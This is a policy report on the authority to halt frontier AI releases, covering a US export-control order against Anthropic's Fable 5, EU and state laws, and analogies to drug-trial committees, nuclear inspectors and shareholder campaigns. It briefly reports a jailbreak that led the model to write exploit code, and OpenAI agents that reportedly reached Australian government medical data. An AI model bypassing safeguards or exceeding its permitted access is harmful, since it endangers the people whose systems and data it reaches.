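Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful model for the general public, on 9 June 2026. A small group of partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

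*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

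The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no way to check users' nationality that fast, so it cut off all users worldwide.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model (meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far).

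The order's legal basis is open to doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted nationals of every foreign country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers typing a question and getting an answer, because the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible, since some answers might count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law was insufficient. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

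Before that, on 26 June, the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at over 100. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It works in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and Spencer Fane notes that its letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

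The order did not affect Anthropic's core strategy. Its other models stayed on sale, and the order did not stop it from training new ones. The lasting change is that Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, which gives officials a better chance to object before a release.

### The request about cryptography

In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request from the administration and said it was unclear whether every developer had complied. Intelligence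 officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered with a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read this as a rejection of calls to restrict such research. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

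It is unclear exactly what the NSA asked for and whether any company stopped. If the reports are right, the companies could refuse, so a pause would have counted as voluntary. Anthropic could not refuse once it had Commerce's letter. But the order against Fable came after Anthropic had refused a request, so companies have reason to take the next one seriously.

There may have been other such halts. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, any public list of government halts is incomplete, and outsiders cannot judge whether the secret ones were justified.

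### Which laws can stop a model

Most laws written for frontier AI do not let a regulator stop a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the main state laws as transparency measures, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

| Law | What it requires | Can a regulator stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
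| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports | Yes, within the EU |
| US export controls | A licence, if the Commerce Department demands one | Yes in practice, but the legal reach is disputed |

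The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation of the New York law at $1 million. That is small for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the level at which the law applies. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company has broken its own safety rules, but can't keep the model off the market. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the law dropped it.

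These laws may still have some indirect effect through directors' duty of oversight, because a board that ignored false safety reports would be taking a legal risk as well as a business one. That risk gives directors a reason to check the reports, but not to hold back a model the company has described honestly.

The European Commission has much stronger powers, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. If it has serious concerns about a general-purpose model, the EU AI Act lets it request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer could still offer the model outside Europe.

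The federal government has no licensing system for AI models. Spencer Fane notes that an executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance, ten days before the Commerce Department demanded a licence for Fable.

### Whether a company should decide alone

OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit for its caution but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was making the decision at all.

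His main reason is money. A developer earns more if it has the best model on the market, and some of OpenAI's users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. The people a dangerous model might harm have no say in the decision. Suppose a release is worth 10 to the developer and a disaster would cause losses of 1,000, of which the developer would bear 50. Given everyone's losses, the developer should hold the model back if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but it would release the model at anything up to 20% if it considered only its own.

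Jackson also worries that Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, which are behind, have strong incentives to rush even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly. If five developers each had a dangerous model and each independently had a 90% chance of holding it back, all five would do so 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A single regulator that was right 90% of the time would hold back all five models 90% of the time, but its mistakes would apply to every developer.

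He gives reasons to distrust OpenAI in particular. Its agents had repeatedly targeted outside organisations, and after they got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. It also planned to build later models on the same base as the shelved one, and the public has only the company's promise that it will correct the faults first.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises a different concern about leaving such decisions to a company. It argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they know best, and that this lets them justify claiming the final say over a technology that could rival the power of states. Even a careful company may have no right to decide for everybody else. Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

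### Speed, expertise and politics

Governments can act very quickly when they improvise, but they are slow at writing good rules. Commerce stopped Fable three days after its release. Amodei warns that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress may need to pass a law. Even with rules in place, the FAA let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash.

Regulators may also misunderstand what they are regulating. Anthropic found in its tests that several less capable models, including a rival's, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the order "so badly drafted" that it might not cover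 chatbots at all.

In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the government was demanding the impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find the flaws in it. He was at least partly wrong, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique. But its classifier now stops more harmless requests, which is the kind of drawback he had in mind.

Much of the evidence against the order comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The government has its own experts. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, and VandeHei says the NSA can test the best models. The problem may be that the officials who sign orders don't have to consult these experts. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had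 not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The most serious reply is that officials with the power to stop models may use it against companies they dislike. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the letter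 gave no specific reasons, outsiders have little evidence with which to test either account.

These objections count more against the way Commerce acted than against outside authority in general. The FAA and the Federal Reserve published their reasons and conditions, so Boeing and Wells Fargo knew what they had to do. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

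A dangerous model could reach hundreds of millions of people before a hearing ends. One compromise would be an emergency order that lapses after two weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons and lets the company reply. Under that rule, Commerce could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to publish its reasons by 26 June.

Even a well-designed power to block releases would leave a large gap, because a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Jackson himself points to breaches by models that OpenAI developed for internal use. A regulator who could only block releases would have had no power over those models or over the training of the next one.

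## Independent review bodies in medicine, nuclear power and technology

Drug companies often appoint outside committees to monitor large trials of products still in development. These committees can advise a company to stop a trial. The American nuclear industry set up its own group of inspectors, and several technology companies have appointed panels of outside experts.

### How a data monitoring committee works

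In a typical large drug trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or another treatment, and neither the patients, their doctors nor the company knows who got which. This keeps people's hopes from biasing the results, but it also means that nobody running the trial would notice if the drug were killing patients. In a heart disease trial, for example, patients die in both groups, so one death proves very little, and only comparing the groups can reveal the harm.

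The company responsible for a clinical trial, known as the sponsor, can appoint a data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician. The committee is often the only group that sees results broken down by treatment while the trial is running, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator. The idea goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to the National Heart Institute doubted that people who had designed a trial could judge its early results objectively.

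Members can take a fee for their work but should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. Sincere dissenters improved a group's thinking in Nemeth's experiments, but a committee that compares death counts with a fixed limit probably needs a dissenter less than a board debating a plan does.

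The sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter before anyone analyses the results, and ideally before the first patient joins. It sets out what the committee will see, when it will meet and what it may recommend. The charter can also include statistical limits for stopping the trial, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect and a committee tests for a difference ten times during the trial, using the usual 5% limit each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, compared with about 5% if the limit is 1%.

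The FDA thinks it is usually right to require less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial early. Some trials require strong proof of either. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the protocol for a trial of anti-clotting drugs in people who had survived a brain haemorrhage, suggests that stopping early may require a difference of at least three standard errors. At a single check, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 0.3% of the time.

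Committees often tell the sponsor very little. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the people running the trial learn only whether the committee wants them to continue. Managers can't dispute early results or choose which ones to pass on, because they haven't seen them. This avoids the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model, where a chief executive keeps bad news from a strict board.

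The sponsor still makes the final decision, but ignoring the committee's advice is awkward. FDA rules require a sponsor to investigate whether the safety findings behind a recommendation are reportable. The protocol for *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, a trial in teenagers with bowel disease, requires the sponsor to explain any rejection of the advice to an ethics committee.

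American regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. Elsewhere, having one is largely a professional norm. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, tells researchers to describe their committee or explain why they don't need one. The FDA's newer guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

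### The end of torcetrapib

In 2006 Pfizer was the world's largest drug maker, with about $50 billion in yearly sales. Roughly a quarter came from Lipitor, which lowers "bad" cholesterol and could lose patent protection as early as 2010. Pfizer hoped to follow it with torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol, and planned to sell the two together. Berenson (2006) reported in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* that the company had spent nearly $1 billion on torcetrapib, though CBS News put the cost at around $800 million.

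The main trial had 15,067 patients, half taking torcetrapib with Lipitor and half taking Lipitor alone. The committee checked deaths every month and other outcomes, such as strokes and heart attacks, every quarter, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006). In late October 2006 the committee finished a full quarterly review and said the trial could continue. On Thursday 30 November Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important new heart treatments in decades.

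The next day the committee counted 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others. It had agreed in advance to act if the difference in deaths reached a p-value of 0.01, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006).

A rough calculation shows how close the numbers were to that limit. If torcetrapib made no difference, each death would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. With 133 deaths, the difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of √133, or about 11.5. The actual difference was 31, and

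31 / √133 ≈ 2.7.

Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 0.7% of the time. That is just past the limit, and a slightly different split of the same 133 deaths would have fallen short:

| Deaths with torcetrapib and without | Difference divided by √133 | Probability by chance | Past the 0.01 limit? | Past three standard errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 and 52 | 2.5 | 0.012 | No | No |
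| 82 and 51 | 2.7 | 0.007 | Yes | No |
| 84 and 49 | 3.0 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |

Under a strict rule of three standard errors, the deaths alone would not have justified stopping that day. But the committee also had evidence that heart failure and other problems were more common with torcetrapib. In the analysis published later, the risk of death was 58% higher in that group. Nobody is certain why. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), the drug raised blood pressure, but the patients whose blood pressure rose most were less likely to die than the others.

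Pfizer's chief scientist heard the news at seven on Saturday morning. The company's leaders were on a conference call by eight and decided within three hours to stop the trial. That evening they announced that they were abandoning torcetrapib altogether.

The halt was technically voluntary, but Pfizer's managers had very little choice about the trial. To continue it, they would have had to keep giving patients a drug that independent experts thought was killing them, and defend that to the FDA. Ending the whole development programme was more clearly their own decision, because the committee had recommended ending only the one study.

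Losing torcetrapib hurt Pfizer's plan to replace Lipitor but did not change its core strategy of developing and selling patented drugs. In its statement that day, Pfizer (2006) promised faster cost cuts and more deals to obtain drugs from other companies, and kept its target of about six new products a year from 2010.

### INPO and Peach Bottom

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all nuclear plants, so each company has a strong interest in how the others run theirs. INPO's inspectors visit plants, grade them and report privately to the company's chief executive. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents this self-regulation as a surprising success, but it took a long time to work at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors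 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, later set out the history in a letter to a special committee of the company's board. After a visit in December 1984, inspectors had told the chief executive that performance was declining. A year later they put the plant in INPO's lowest category, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave similar warnings, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November 1986, but the reactors kept running.

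The reactors stopped because of six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers first complained to the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. The NRC's regional office received the information on 24 March 1987, and the agency ordered the shutdown a week later. Staff interviewed afterwards also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

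Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff. It removed shift superintendents and the plant manager, and sent the NRC a recovery plan in August. That month, Pate told the board's special committee that the underlying problem was at headquarters and that any improvement was unlikely to last. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

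INPO also had to press the company for information. When Pate asked to see its internal investigation in December, the chief operating officer resisted and agreed only after a long conversation. INPO's representative found about seven inches of interview records, which described worse behaviour than the company had reported.

Pate then wrote to the board on 11 January 1988, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complaining that nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its nuclear insurer, the plant's co-owners, the NRC and every director. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC and wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility (Austin, 1988).

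James Everett, the chairman and chief executive, and John Austin, the president, retired in March, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group, dates Austin's resignation to 3 February. On either date, Austin left within weeks of the letter, after INPO had complained privately for three years.

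The letter was not the only pressure on the directors. The shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric $58 million in 1987 alone, and the company could not restart without the NRC's approval. INPO had no power to close a reactor. Its letter probably mattered because the directors already had an expensive problem, and an expert body with no wish to damage the industry was telling them that their executives were the cause.

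Pate also warned against adding too many overseers. The company's new plan included extra inspectors, outside advisers, an expanded review board and further groups to monitor the other overseers. He thought some of this was necessary, but that all of it together would lead staff to believe top management did not trust its line managers, and would make it harder to hold anyone responsible. He would have preferred the company to replace more of the managers.

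### The panels at Axon, Google and Meta

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones that could stop such attacks. The board objected in public, and nine of its twelve members resigned. Smith paused the project within days of announcing it. The members had no power to make him pause it, and many other people disliked the idea of armed drones in schools, so it is hard to know how much the resignations contributed.

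Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on AI on 26 March 2019. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is much sturdier. Meta funds it through a separate trust and has committed to obey its rulings on whether particular posts stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy, but Meta must respond to them. In 2021 the board complained that Meta had not been fully open about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

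In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Its Oversight Board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily but could not reverse them. The board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it has no control over the rules that apply to billions of others or over how the company makes its money.

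### Why some of these bodies stopped something

| Body | What it could see | Stopping rule set in advance | Who had to act | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib committee | Deaths in each group, every month | Yes | Pfizer, which also answered to the FDA | One drug |
| INPO | Plant inspections and some internal records | No | Nobody, until the NRC intervened | Nothing directly; the NRC closed the plant |
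| Axon's ethics board | Plans that Axon showed it | No | Nobody | One project, paused |
| Google's council | Nothing, as it never met | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Disputed posts and what Meta supplied | No | Meta, on particular posts | Decisions on those posts |

The torcetrapib committee needed access to data, but access was not sufficient elsewhere. INPO knew a great deal about Peach Bottom by the end of 1984 but had no rule requiring a plant with a bad grade to shut down. If the industry had agreed to close any plant in the lowest category until it improved, the reactors would have stopped in early 1986, over a year before the NRC's order.

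A rule set in advance also makes objecting less frightening. Directors in Warther's model stay silent because they don't know whether colleagues will support them. Members of a trial committee with an agreed limit of 0.01 can point to that limit, which the sponsor accepted before anyone knew the results.

Publicity helped Axon's board, and Pate's request for copies made it harder for Philadelphia Electric's executives to keep his criticism private. But publicity ended Google's council, and a data monitoring committee depends on secrecy until it has something to recommend. Going public seems most useful to members who have no other power and are willing to lose their seats.

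AI developers could copy parts of the medical system. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could agree with the company that training will pause if a model breaks out of its test environment twice. Outside reviewers can also get access to confidential material, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2026. Choosing what to count is harder. A drug trial has a comparison group and enough deaths to measure a difference. AI developers have no such group, because nobody can keep a new model from affecting half the world, and a limit based on catastrophes would take effect too late. INPO faced a similar difficulty at Peach Bottom, which had not had a serious accident, so it graded how people ran the plant.

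None of these bodies was responsible for judging whether the company should be in its line of business, and the strategies mostly survived. Other drug makers kept testing drugs similar to torcetrapib. One of them, dalcetrapib, raised good cholesterol by 40% in a large trial without a significant effect on heart attacks and similar events, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Peach Bottom restarted in 1989. Corbin McNeill, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to fix its nuclear operations, later ran the company and helped lead the merger that created Exelon, the largest nuclear operator in the United States. Axon's drone project stopped, but the company kept expanding in police technology. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a combination the ethics board had advised against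 six years earlier.

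## Owners who challenged a strategy: shareholder votes, activist funds and foundations

Shareholders seldom use their power to elect a board that wants a different strategy, since most can sell their shares in seconds if they dislike a company's plans. A few funds do campaign to replace directors, and some foundations hold enough votes to replace them without a campaign.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

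In December 2020 a new hedge fund, Engine No. 1, challenged ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, which was heading for a $22 billion loss that year. The fund wanted major changes in Exxon's strategy and investment priorities, and it nominated four candidates for the board (Van Wert, *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*, 2021).

The fund Engine No. 1 owned only 0.02% of Exxon, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). Exxon spent tens of millions of dollars on public relations to fend off climate activists. It also added three directors of its own choosing to deflect the challenge, including a former head of the Malaysian oil company Petronas (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, 2021). But BlackRock, Exxon's second-largest shareholder, backed three of the fund's candidates, as Hart Energy reported.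 Three of the fund's candidates won seats on the 12-member board in May 2021.

The campaign cost Engine No. 1 over $15 million, according to Shareholder Forum's *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge* (2021). An owner of 0.02% gets 0.02% of any gain, so to earn the money back on its shares alone, the fund needed Exxon's value to rise by

$15 million / 0.0002 = $75 billion,

or about 30%. Every other shareholder would enjoy the same rise for free. A new fund may also value the publicity, but few investors will accept those terms. If the change they want would lower profits, they have no gain to set against the cost at all.

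Exxon's strategy hardly changed. In 2022 it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn. In May 2024 it completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources that more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin, a Texan oil region, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024). Exxon's board had approved the deal unanimously, including the directors Engine No. 1 put there. Climate activists had already concluded that the campaign achieved little, according to *Exxon and Engine No. 1* (2023).

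The result is less surprising given why shareholders voted as they did. Many of the institutions that backed Engine No. 1 were angry about Exxon's weak financial performance, which an oil company can improve by spending more carefully on oil. Sustainable Investor's *Exxon Exits* quotes a manager at the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS calling the 2021 meeting "the perfect storm". By 2022 oil prices had soared and the anger was gone. Three directors on a board of 12 would also have needed four allies to win any vote.

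### What activist funds usually change

Research on hundreds of other campaigns suggests that activist funds do change companies, sometimes including their strategy, and usually to shareholders' benefit. Alon Brav and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, studied American campaigns from 2001 to 2006. The funds got at least part of what they wanted in about two thirds of cases. Share prices rose by about 7% more than expected around the announcement, and the gains were largest where a fund wanted the company to sell itself or refocus its business. Afterwards the companies paid more to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often.

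It is less certain whether the companies end up better run. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure (2019), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found that the good long-term returns came from the smallest fifth of the companies, worth $22 million on average. For the rest, the returns were indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth tens of thousands of times as much as those small companies, so the successes are weak evidence of how activism would affect them.

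Activists can also reduce harm without meaning to. In *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that factories' releases of toxic chemicals fell by about 17% after a hedge fund targeted their owner, mainly because the factories produced less. A fund might similarly slow down an AI developer that it thinks is wasting money on computing power, but it would have no reason to if the spending was profitable.

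In 2020 the oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% within ten years. In February 2025, soon after the activist fund Elliott built a stake of around 5%, BP raised its yearly spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion and cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion. BP had already been retreating from its promise for two years, so Elliott wasn't solely responsible. But Elliott helped turn BP back towards oil within four years of another fund's failure to turn Exxon away from it. Both companies moved towards what shareholders expected to be more profitable.

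### Meta's founder and the metaverse

Even that kind of pressure works poorly if a founder has most of the votes. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta to show its commitment to the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, then reported these operating losses:

| Year | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
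| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |

In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut its payroll costs by at least 20% and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Days later Meta's shares fell by nearly a quarter in one day. Mark Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people in November and cut another 10,000 jobs the next year. Shareholders could put pressure on Meta by selling, since a low share price hurts a company that pays its staff partly in shares.

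But Zuckerberg kept the part of the strategy he cared about. Reality Labs' losses grew in every following year and totaled about $77 billion over the five years in the table. In January 2026 Meta cut over a thousand jobs in the division and moved money from virtual worlds to glasses. By then Zuckerberg was far more interested in AI, so this looks like a voluntary halt.

A shareholder vote could not have forced one. With Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes against it, a proposal can get at most 39%. In 2024 a proposal to give each Meta share one vote received about 26%. If all the support came from outsiders, at least two thirds of their votes were in favour:

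26 / 39 ≈ 67%.

The true share was higher, because Zuckerberg always votes and some outside shareholders don't. At an ordinary company, a majority that size would at least embarrass the directors, who would need the same shareholders' votes for re-election a year later, but Meta's directors needed only Zuckerberg's.

### Votes on the risks of AI

Shareholders of large technology companies have begun to propose reports and committees on the risks of AI, and the same arithmetic helps to interpret those votes. The percentages below are approximate, and the last column assumes that founders voted against each proposal.

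| Company and meeting | Request | Share of all votes in favour | Share of outsiders' votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% | Over 40% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A similar report | 18% | Over 35% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% | 11% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains data for AI | 36% | 36% |

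Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 51% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has roughly a tenth of its votes, and Microsoft has no dominant owner. So concern among other owners is quite broad at Meta and Alphabet despite the low figures there, while Amazon's low figure hides hardly any.

Founders are not the only obstacle. It is not certain that any of the four proposals won a majority of outside votes, and Microsoft's shareholders could have passed theirs but did not. The requests were also mild. Shareholders asked for information or a committee, and three of the four proposals concerned misinformation or data rather than loss of control of an AI system. They did not ask any company to stop developing more capable models. Even a majority would not have bound the directors, because such proposals are normally advisory.

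A further problem for shareholders who fear a catastrophe from AI is that, if one developer stops, investors expect its rivals to take its customers. The developer's shareholders would lose money and get only a small part of the benefit from the added safety. Large index funds own shares in most of the big technology companies and might gain from a halt that covered all of them, but shareholders can't impose one through a vote at a single company's annual meeting.

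### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

A controlling foundation doesn't need to persuade other shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but holds about 77% of the votes.

Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable company in 2023, then lost ground in the United States to Eli Lilly. Novo's share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. His successor cut about 9,000 jobs in September.

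The Foundation wanted to go further. Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run the company for 16 years and thought the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. The board's chair, Helge Lund, agreed to bring in some new directors but wanted to keep enough of the old ones for continuity. The Foundation insisted on a much larger change. On 21 October the company announced that Lund and six other independent directors would leave. On 14 November a special shareholders' meeting elected the Foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair.

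The public dispute lasted 24 days, whereas some American boards can make their owners wait for two annual elections. The Foundation had the authority, was willing to use it, and faced no owner who could reverse its decision. Its chair also knew the business well enough to disagree with the directors about it, which few outside shareholders can do.

But the Foundation used its power to make the company compete harder, and never questioned whether Novo Nordisk should sell obesity drugs. Its objectives are to provide a stable basis for the company and to support research, hospitals and humanitarian work, and it needs the company's dividends to fund most of that support. The case therefore shows that a foundation can make a company change course quickly when it is losing money, but not what a foundation would do if the company's course were profitable and dangerous.

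### How long foundation-owned companies last

Denmark has many companies owned by foundations, including the brewer Carlsberg, so researchers can compare them with other companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies keep the same owner for longer, replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

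A longer time horizon should make it easier to give up next year's profits to avoid a disaster in ten years. Borrowing less also helps, because lenders have less power to object if the company stops an activity. HBOS could hardly have slowed its growth without upsetting the investors it borrowed from. But a foundation that rarely replaces managers may also leave a bad strategy alone for longer.

Some of the difference in survival could arise because founders have little reason to give a foundation a company that is about to fail. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen avoided this problem by comparing 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with one another. The more separate a foundation's board was from its company's managers, the more profitable the company tended to be. Separation may help a foundation to judge the company as an outside owner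 would. By this measure, Novo Nordisk moved in the wrong direction in 2025, since Sørensen now chairs both the Foundation and the company.

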